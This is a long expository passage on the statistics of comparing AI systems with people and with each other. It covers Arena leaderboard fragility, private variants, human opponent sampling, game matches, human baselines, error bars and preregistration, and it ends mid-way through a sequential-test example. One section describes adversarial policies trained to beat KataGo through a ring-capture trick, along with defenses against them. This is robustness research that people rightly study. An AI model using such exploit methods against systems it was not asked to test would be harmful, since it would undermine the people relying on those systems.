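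### Removing a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes somebody would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

- Take two models that are close together, such as the first and the second.
- Estimate how much each vote in the data, including votes on other models, contributes to the gap between them.
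- Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
- Recalculate all the ratings from the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step is exact, so every reversal they report is real, though the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would cause the same reversal. They also tested the ranks based on intervals, where several models can share first place, by counting the votes needed to add a model to the leading group or remove one from it.

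| Platform | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the leading group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 |

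In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect ratings most because a vote moves a rating in proportion to how surprising the result is. A defeat counts for 0.95 if the model had a 95% chance of winning, and for 0.5 if the two models were evenly matched. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one such upset raises the rating by roughly 695 × 0.95/5,000 = 0.13 points.

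Two votes could therefore decide first place only because the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were a fraction of a point apart. The margin of error at 5,000 votes is about 10 points, so an ordinary confidence interval would also have shown that their order was close to a coin flip. The two-vote result adds little to that for this pair.

The interval-based ranks also have a sharp boundary. A model shares first place if its interval touches the leader's, but not if it falls a tenth of a point short. When two intervals barely touch or barely miss, a few votes are enough to change the leading group. On Search Arena, changing the leading group took fewer votes than changing the leader.

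MT-bench had the most robust ranking of the chatbot platforms. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and 80 carefully written questions may be the reason. But it compared only six models, and the gap between the top two may have been larger than on the other platforms. Basketball rankings can be fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

The percentages also depend on which total is used. When Carbon led Argon by 4 points, removing one of its wins against an equal opponent would have lowered its rating by about 347/4,273 = 0.08 points, so removing about 50 such wins would have erased the lead. Those 50 votes are 1.2% of the votes on Carbon and 0.0005% of all the votes on the site.

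### Why this differs from sampling error

Sampling error, which standard errors and confidence intervals measure, shrinks as votes accumulate, but sensitivity to removed votes need not.

Suppose model A beats model B in 5,144 of 10,000 direct votes, or 51.4%. A leads by 288 votes, or 2.9 standard errors. Removing 289 of A's wins, 2.9% of all votes, would put B ahead. After a million votes at the same rate, A would lead by 28,800 votes, or 29 standard errors, and sampling error would no longer matter. But removing 2.9% of the votes, all of them wins for A, would still put B ahead.

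Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each platform. The leader changed in 23 of the 100 trials with Chatbot Arena's human votes and in none on any other platform, so careless voters who favor no particular model do little harm. Errors that favor one model are more dangerous, because a tiny share of votes can cancel a tiny lead. Researchers have shown that deliberately manipulated votes can also change the top ranks, and Chatbot Arena filters out voters with unusual voting patterns.

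### Private variants

Developers can test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena under code names before choosing one to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million Arena votes on 243 models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but Arena's operators agree that they allow this kind of testing.

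How much testing multiple variants helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve, so the gain depended entirely on the width chosen for the curve. In the reply's own simulation, 50 identical variants had negligible differences in their final ratings.

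The formula for the margin of error gives a rough estimate of how much luck adds. If 27 identical variants get 1,000 votes each, each rating has a standard error of 347/√1,000 = 11 points. The highest of the 27 ratings is on average 2.0 standard errors too high, so luck adds about 22 points. With 3,000 votes each, it adds about 13. Either amount is much less than 100 points but matters near the top, where only 14 points separated 5th place from 15th on November 22.

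Variants that really differ can produce a larger gain, most of it real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 1,000 votes. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²) = 23, and the best of 27 is about 46 points above average. By the shrinkage formula, about 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. The developer has found a variant that Arena's voters prefer, though it may be no better at anything else. The two sides of the dispute are partly measuring different things.

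Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That 17-point gap is 1.1 standard errors, a size that is common by chance. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects at least some real difference between the versions.

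LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. The calculation bears this out if the model stays on the site. If a variant's first 3,000 votes overstated its score by 13 points, another 20,000 votes would reduce the error to about 1.7 points (13 × 3,000/23,000). But developers announce a model's rank at launch, when the error is largest.

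Fresh votes also help only if people voted on the same model that the public gets. In a podcast that Willison quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had not tuned the released version of Llama 4 for the leaderboard and that it was therefore "further down" the rankings.

The operators have since changed some of the rules. They now disclose that every developer may test several variants. Since September 2025, they have also marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked them to go further by setting a fixed limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time, and publishing every variant's score. Under a policy last updated on April 30, 2026, Arena (2026) still gives the results to the developer in private, so readers can't tell how many variants the developer of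 a new top-ranked model chose from.

### Unequal votes and withdrawn models

LMArena doesn't show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, while the highest share for any model from the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Part of this imbalance came from LMArena's published *Leaderboard Policy*, which gave the top ten models extra weight to give visitors a better experience.

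Ten times as many votes make the margin of error √10 = 3.2 times narrower, but they don't raise the rating by themselves. The larger advantage is that developers can learn from the questions. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from Arena users:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
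| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 205 Elo points, and general knowledge didn't improve at all. The winners were chosen by an AI judge rather than people, and a leading model already trained on similar data would presumably gain much less. Still, the effect is many times larger than the gaps at the top of the leaderboard, so even a small fraction of it would matter to the ranks.

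A model withdrawn from the leaderboard keeps the rating it earned on older questions, even though the questions change. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was withdrawn in 2023 therefore probably has too low a rating, and this also distorts the ratings of the models it was compared with. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing without any notice, while the official list of retired models had only 47. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

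Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models and found that withdrawing one halfway through, as the questions changed, produced a completely different order. But they gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first type of question and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that withdrawals can change a ranking, but not that they have changed the real ranking much. The newest models are probably the least affected, because they mostly answer the same current questions. The operators promised to mark retired models clearly, and they now publish removals.

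### What more votes cannot fix

If a trait unrelated to quality wins a model one extra vote in every hundred, the model's rating rises by about 7 points, which is as large as Carbon's lead. Collecting more votes would make the rating more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

Arena's voters are self-selected, and they choose the questions. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. On November 22, a third of the votes were on software and IT questions, where Carbon led by 1 point. Since it led by 7 overall, its lead on everything else must have been about 10. If two-thirds of the questions had been about software, its overall lead would have been about 4 points. No mix is right for everybody, so the overall rank measures something few users need to know.

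Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that most voters judge the answers sensibly, but it doesn't show that their questions are typical of what other people ask.

Sometimes new votes bring new biases. In March 2026 the operators began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two models, and in May they started counting those votes. They noticed that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. The bias toward the left largely cancels out if every model appears equally often on each side, but the bias toward the same company doesn't, because it favors companies whose models people already use. The operators added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, which should remove most of the effect but can't correct for biases that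 nobody has noticed.

People tend to prefer longer and more elaborately formatted answers, and Arena's main ranking corrects for this. Muse Wonder comes directly after Argon in the corrected table above, but five Claude models separated them in an uncorrected version from before Carbon arrived. Later votes may explain some of the difference, but the correction probably affects Muse Wonder's rank more than luck does. It isn't obvious which version is fairer, since good formatting can make an answer more useful as well as more attractive.

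Finally, a single number can't describe some preferences, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose there are three models and three equal groups of voters:

- One group prefers A to B and B to C.
- One prefers B to C and C to A.
- One prefers C to A and A to B.

If two-thirds of voters prefer chatbot A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, then with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating. It predicts that every contest is even, although each one is really 67 to 33. A million more votes would make the ratings extremely precise without improving the predictions. Comparing the predictions with direct votes would reveal the error, since about 70 votes on one pair are enough to tell 67% from 50%.

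## Which people the AI beat, and under what conditions

Chatbot voters can share a bias that more votes won't remove, and matches against people have a similar limit. Playing more matches against the same person gives a more precise estimate of how an AI does against that person, but little information about how it would do against anyone else.

### Counting players as well as games

Suppose an AI's true win rate averages 70% across some large group of people, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between players. A test draws m players at random from the group and plays n games with each. The standard error of the average win rate is then

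√(B/m + W/(m × n))

B is the variance between players, here 0.15² = 0.0225. W is the variance of a single game against a given player, which averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.0225 = 0.1875. Extra games against the same players shrink only the second term. With 1,000 games in total:

| Players | Games with each | Standard error for the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 |
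| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

The 1,000 games against one player measure the AI's win rate against that player with a standard error of about 1.4 points. As an estimate of its win rate against the group, the result has a standard error of 15.1 points, about ten times as large, and a million more games against the same player would only reduce that to 15.0.

Whether the number of games or the number of opponents matters more depends on the claim. Ataraxos's 20 Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer are good evidence that it was better than him. They are also some evidence about weaker players, who would usually do worse than a champion. But 20 games against one person can't rule out that a weaker player whose style is awkward for Ataraxos would do better.

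### Two months on Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the area near their own cells, and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered a program in the site's public one-on-one ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026. The program had learned only from games against itself, and it didn't change during the two months. These are its results against people:

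| Opponent's rating | Wins–losses | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 or more | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 263–67 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 198–37 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% |
| All | 877–192 | 82.0% |

If all 1,069 games were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 82% would be 2.3 percentage points. But one player, Mithraaaa, played 249 of them, and another played 130. The program played against more than 150 accounts, but because their shares of the games were unequal, the effective number of players was about 13. This number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

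The variation between players can be estimated by the same subtraction as for the baseball table. Among the 21 people who played at least ten games, the win rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, and luck explains more than half of that variance. This leaves a true standard deviation of about 8 points. The standard error is therefore

√(0.08²/13 + 0.15/1,069) = 0.025

The margin grows from 2.3 points to about 5. Even so, the result is still far from 50%, so the program was clearly better than the average opponent it met.

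Straka and colleagues tried to show that the program was better than the best people by counting its games against the two highest-rated humans up to September 20. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18 (one-sided p = 0.032). The evidence that it is better than shimatetsu is much weaker than it looks. The score was 25–17 in the original two-month window (one-sided p of about 0.14), and the program won seven of the eight games played after that window closed. If the end date isn't fixed in advance, the usual p-value is too small.

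### The highest of 14,613 ratings

Two opponents can't represent everybody on the ladder, so Straka and colleagues also recalculated the ratings of all its players from the 173,776 ranked games of those two months. They merged accounts that players had confirmed as their own, started everyone at 1500 and updated the Elo ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

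The constant K sets how quickly a rating reacts to new results. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games, which is about 40 games at K = 10 and 10 games at K = 40.

At K = 20, the program finished 137 points above the highest-rated person. To test how firm this lead was, the researchers drew 62 days at random from the 62 days of play, allowing repeats, and replayed those days' games in order. They did this 20,000 times, each time recording the program's lead over the highest-rated person in that trial. The lead exceeded −6.6 points in 95% of the trials, so by this standard the data didn't quite rule out a better human. When only the 571 people with at least 100 games were counted, this lower bound rose to +17.0 points.

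Luck explains why the bound moved. At K = 20, a result between equal players moves each rating by 10 points. These random changes build up until the expected scores pull the rating back, and in the long run they have a standard deviation of about √(87 × K) = 42 points. If 571 equally good people had ratings this noisy, the highest would on average be about 130 points too high. Real players differ in skill, which reduces the effect, but the top human rating probably still includes a lot of luck. The program's rating has ordinary noise too, but nobody picked the program out of thousands for its high rating, so the comparison favors the people.

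Drawing days at random adds more luck. If a player with 60 games has one very good day and that day is drawn three times, the player's rating rises sharply. In 43% of the trials, the strongest rival among people with at least 50 games had played between 50 and 100. Excluding these players would remove a lot of noise, but it would also exclude a brilliant newcomer.

Straka and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds afterward. The choice of K matters even more:

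| K | Lead over the best human | Lower bound, all players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 154 | +66.4 |
| 20 | 137 | −6.6 |
| 40 | 156 | −101.6 |

No minimum number of games makes the lower bound positive at K = 40. Even the +17.0 is a one-sided bound, and the two-sided 95% interval for the same comparison runs from −7 to +247, which includes zero. A different rating system, OpenSkill, gives the program a 98% to 99% chance of being better than all 571 regular players. If the uncertainty about inactive players grows with time, that chance falls to between 65% and 72%.

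The program was probably the strongest player on the ladder. It came first under every rating method, and its score against Mithraaaa corresponds to a lead of 180 Elo points. The change from −6.6 to +17.0 adds little evidence of this, because a small change in who counts as a rival was enough to produce it.

### OpenAI Five meets the public

Berner, Brockman and colleagues at OpenAI had faced the same problem with the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five each defend a base. Their program, OpenAI Five, lost to professionals in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. If two teams are equally good, each has a one-in-four chance of winning both games. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner and colleagues accept that one such match doesn't prove the program could handle everything people might try.

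A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins, since people often quit when they are losing. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

With so many teams, the average is a precise estimate for the kind of people who volunteered, but a poor guide to the best of them. Only 29 teams won any games, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team had 10 of the 42 human wins. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) adds that those ten came in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of humans winning all ten games in a given run would be less than 1 in 10²¹. This team must have been much stronger than the rest or have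 found something that worked against the AI.

### AlphaStar under tighter rules

Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game of building bases and commanding armies. It beat two professionals in private matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019, then lost a live game to one of them, known as MaNa. In the private games, AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once. For the live game, the developers made it move a camera around the map, as people must. The loss might be due to the camera, MaNa's experience of the earlier games or luck, and one game isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

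According to *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, the January version also played only one of the game's three races. Later that year, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in the official online league, where it played all three races with limits on its speed. Its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

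This test was broader and better controlled, and it supported a more modest conclusion. In a league of 100,000 people, a player ranked above 99.8% would still have 200 people ahead. According to The Register's *DeepMind's AI bot proves better than 99.8% of fleshy humans* (2019), AlphaStar wasn't good enough for the professional world championship.

Secrecy made the test fairer because it stopped people from treating the games as a stunt, but it also made the test easier for the AI because its opponents couldn't prepare. Professionals at a tournament face opponents who have studied their games. Scientific American reports that some players became suspicious after 50 games, because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

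### What would make a match fair

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which the conditions can favor one side:

| Dimension | What may differ |
| --- | --- |
| Input | What each side can perceive, and how easily |
| Output | Speed, precision and the available actions |
| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones |
| Knowledge | Opening books, tables and records of the opponent |
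| Computing power | Energy, cost or the number of positions examined |
| Psychology | Fear, fatigue and other effects on performance |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge, such as that dragons are dangerous |

OpenAI Five had more information and far more practice than the people it played. It received the health and position of every visible unit several times a second, while a person has to click on units to see some of their details. The games in its four days of public play added up to 10.7 years, which GamesBeat compares to about 12 minutes of the program's training. Its match against professionals used only 17 of the game's 117 playable characters and left out several items. Both teams played under these limits, but the program had trained for exactly this version, while the professionals' experience was mostly with the full game.

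The Generals.io match was more even on speed, because the game allows each side one move every half second. But the program kept exact records of what it had seen, including the last known size of enemy armies that had moved out of sight, while people have to rely on memory.

Preparation is harder to judge. The Deep Blue team could study Kasparov's published games, but Kasparov complained that he hadn't been given the machine's. None of the team's preparation specifically for Kasparov came up in the 1997 match, so this advantage probably didn't decide it. Better preparation and a better memory count as skill among people, but Canaan and colleagues point out that they look unfair in a machine.

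They conclude that only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely equal terms. That is a good objection to treating a win at a game as proof of humanlike intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the result itself, since a program with faster reactions can be better at Dota 2 under the rules of the match. The conditions matter when somebody uses the win to support a different claim, such as that the program plans better than people do. A win in a match that limits the program's reaction speed is stronger evidence for that claim.

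### A contest rating that rewards uneven results

The scoring rules can also favor an AI, even when everybody solves the same problems. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. The tasks have no known perfect answer. In one, contestants write a program that plans the shortest delivery route it can find, and they can keep improving the program for hours or weeks.

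OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, earned a contest rating in the top 11.8% of human participants, but its average performance over the same contests was only in the top 22.3%. The site wanted to encourage people to enter often and take risks, so its rating rewards high scores without penalizing low ones. An erratic contestant therefore gets a higher rating than a steady one with the same average.

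The model was erratic. Compared with people who had about the same rating:

| Performance in a contest | o4-mini-high | People with similar ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2400 or more | 5.0% of contests | 4.0% |
| 1600 or more | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The AI did brilliantly slightly more often than these people but did reasonably well much less often. On the 1600 measure, it was closer to people rated about 450 points lower.

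The number of contests also matters. On a subset of ten contests, the same model's rating fell to the top 48.2%, while its average performance was in the top 31.2%. The rating underestimates contestants who have entered only a few times, so here it had the opposite bias. Imajuku and colleagues recommend comparing average performance and looking at its spread, which avoids both biases.

Contest conditions partly explain why the model's results were uneven. It wrote more than 100 programs per problem in four hours, far more than a person could. This helped most in short contests, where its performance averaged 1677, compared with 1307 in contests that give people a week or more. The short-contest result doesn't show that the model could match people's slower, more careful work.

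### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Even a large, representative sample of opponents may not include anyone who knows how to beat the program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The attacking program repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's next move. An early version won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, which worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After the researchers blocked that method, the program won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo usually rated its win as almost certain until just before the capture.

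This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacker, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Giving each player a single rating cannot represent this circle of results.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anybody.

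Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each:

| Defense | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Practicing positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defenses helped. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker after training in which ring positions made up less than 1% of its practice games. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined eight times as many positions. But another attacker still won 42% of games at a much higher search setting. Known attacks were easy to stop, but the defenses did not carry over to new variants that people found no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection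 of attacks might eventually work.

### Average results and deliberate opponents

A win rate is an average over the games that opponents happen to play. Suppose a program always loses from one kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. This weakness lowers its average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, and there is a 74% chance that the position never comes up in a test of 3,000 ordinary games. But an opponent who can force that position wins every game. Playing more ordinary games makes the average more precise, but someone has to search for the weakness deliberately to find it.

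A long match gives one determined person time to look for a program's weaknesses. Mithraaaa played 256 games against the Generals.io program and lost about three-quarters of them. This is only modest evidence that the program has no serious weakness, since KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had used it, before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

People have weaknesses too. Kasparov resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue, and opponents have always prepared for each other's bad habits. But the attacks on KataGo were a harsher test than any person has faced, because the attackers could play millions of games against a frozen copy and look up its next move. Nobody can do that with a human champion. If somebody could, they might find a trick that worked on the champion as well.

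But people can learn during a match. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for rings in the next game, while a frozen program can lose to the same attack hundreds of times. The attack is also simple enough that people can easily teach beginners to stop it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

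For many uses, an AI's average performance is what matters. A Go player reviewing a game needs good advice in ordinary positions. A football forecaster doesn't have to worry that teams will change the result to spoil the forecast. Canaan and colleagues add that advantages that seem unfair in a game, such as fast reactions and access to more information, may be very desirable in practical work.

A program that plays poker for money needs more than a good average, because opponents who find a weakness will come back to exploit it. A bookmaker's program does too, because bettors choose which odds to accept. Even if most of its forecasts are excellent, they can limit their bets to the bad ones.

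## What evidence to require for each claim

A rare weakness disproves the claim that no person can beat a program, but it hardly affects the claim that the program is better than the average player. The four claims that announcements tend to treat as one therefore need different evidence.

An asterisk in the table marks a requirement that already appears in published guidance, usually for question-based tests rather than games. The other requirements follow from the calculations above for matches and contests.

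| Claim | Comparison | Minimum data | Statistic to report | Wording the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI did this once | A named opponent or field, under stated conditions* | One verified result, plus the number of attempts | The score | "Version X beat Y 4–1 in its only match" |
| It is better than this opponent | One unchanged version against one opponent, on the same deals or questions where possible* | Enough games by a power calculation*: about 200 decisive games for a 60% win rate, 23 for 80% | Win rate or average margin, with a 95% interval* | "X is better than Y under these rules" |
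| It is better on average than a group | A fair sample of a named group, doing the same task under the same conditions* | Enough people as well as games: about 35 people with ten games each for a 60% win rate | Average result, with an interval that allows for differences between people | "X does better than the average club player" |
| No person can beat it | Top players and trained attackers, with time to look for weaknesses | No number is enough: 300 games without a defeat still allow a loss rate of 1% | Defeats, and the effort spent looking for them | "Nobody beat X in 300 serious attempts" |

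The 35 people in the third row assume, as before, that the AI's win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Detecting an average of 60% with 80% power takes a standard error of 10/2.8 = 3.6 points, and 35 people with ten games each provide that:

√(0.0225/35 + 0.2175/350) = 0.036

With fewer than 18 people, no number of games would be enough.

The word "superhuman" is missing from the last column because it can mean any of the last three claims.

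### The human side of the comparison

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) noted in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning researchers had no agreed way to measure the people they compared their systems with, and proposed one. Reporting is still poor. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers in *HumanVQA* that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people it was based on. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the studies were done carefully.

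Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They recruited 100 people online to answer two-option questions from ten of these tests, and gave 20 AI models the same questions.

| What people saw | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The image for 0.08 seconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| The question, then the image for 0.08 seconds | 68.7% |
| The image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
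| The question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people in the first row, but only six beat those in the last. The 14-point gap between those rows has a 95% interval of 12.5 to 15.6, so it is far too large to be luck. Someone who wanted to announce that a model had outperformed people could make that result much more likely by showing the people the images only briefly.

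People can do better than even the last row shows. On a test of finding small details in large images, these participants scored 60.6% at best, while the test's creators had reported 98.95% for people. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer formats, but a fixed screen with no zoom probably explains much of the gap. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit on viewing, and either allowing zoom or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

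The choice of people matters as much as the conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing an AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, answer format and tools. This sample suits a claim about educated adults in general, but it would be a poor test of a Go program, since most adults barely know the rules.

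*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, comes closest to a checklist. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with people should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how they scored and what resources they could use. Developers with no human comparison should explain why and give another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

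### Error bars for small tests

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a standard error for every score, paired comparisons of models on the same questions, and a power calculation before the test. With typical assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions.

Miller also showed how to adjust the standard error when questions are related. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong, so the true standard error was about three times the usual estimate, and the test provided about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Repeated games against one person need the same adjustment.

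Miller's basic formula assumes many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely for a perfect score, because a model that gets 20 out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%.

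For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval. The lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval for n correct answers out of n is

n/(n + 1.96²)

For 20 out of 20, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is 20/23.84 = 84%. The Wilson interval is narrower than the exact one. For BKG's four wins in five games, the Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96% and the exact interval from 28% to 99.5%.

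NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes guidance from February 2026, separates two things a percentage can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. OpenAI's system had a benchmark accuracy of 100% on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC final. The lower Wilson limit for its generalized accuracy is 12/15.84 = 76%, so the result is consistent with a system that would fail on nearly a quarter of similar problems.

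NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy in trials with 22 language models. It depends on more assumptions than a simple average does, and NIST wants evaluators to disclose them. This guidance is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and it invited comments on another draft until March 31, 2026.

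### What to fix before the first game

These intervals are valid only if nobody chose the analysis after seeing the scores. Suppose an AI is equal to its opponents and its developer can choose among five independent ways of scoring the match, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them shows a significant difference is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Real alternatives overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer may also have far more than five. Organizers can prevent this by publishing a dated plan before the match. The plan should settle:

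- The number of games, or the rule for stopping.
- The opponents, including how many games a person must have played to count (the Generals.io researchers chose their thresholds afterward).
- The scoring rule, including draws, abandoned games and any correction for luck.
- The version of the model and its settings, such as tools and thinking time.
- The number of entries, including private trials.
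- Publication of every result, including losses and matches that somebody broke off.

The last two are the easiest for outsiders to overlook, but a 4–1 win provides almost no evidence if the developer picked it as the best of ten matches.

Papers often don't report which version of a model they tested or its settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the test took place. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% said whether this feature was on. Yet about half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. This matters most for claims that AI can't do a task. A weak model's failure with reasoning off and no tools is poor evidence for such a claim, just as a win over a beginner is poor evidence that AI can beat experts.

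Gringras and Salahshoor registered their hypotheses in advance and report that one of their three main ones failed. They found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index that puts GPT-5 at 150. Registering hypotheses doesn't replace missing data, though, and most of the test dates used for that figure are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The evidence that papers tend to test models behind the best available is solid, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

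Researchers with a plan can still run other analyses and report whatever they notice afterward, as long as they label it as a new idea and test it on new games.

### Stopping while ahead

Organizers may leave the length of a match open because they often don't know how many games they need, and it seems wasteful to play on once the answer is clear. This gives a large advantage to a developer who can stop the match at any time, because they can stop when their AI is ahead. If two players are equal, each has a 50% chance of being three games ahead at some point in the first 20, and a 92% chance of having the lead at some point in the first 100.

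Significance tests have the same problem. Someone who checks the p-value ten times during a long match between equals, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, will wrongly report a difference about 19% of the time. If the match and the checks continued indefinitely, the p-value would be certain to fall below 5% eventually.

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. It uses the likelihood ratio, which the organizers update after every game. Suppose they want to know whether an AI wins 50% or 60% of its decisive games, with a 5% chance of error in either case. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so each game changes a running total:

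win: ln(0.6/0.5) = +0.182

loss: ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223

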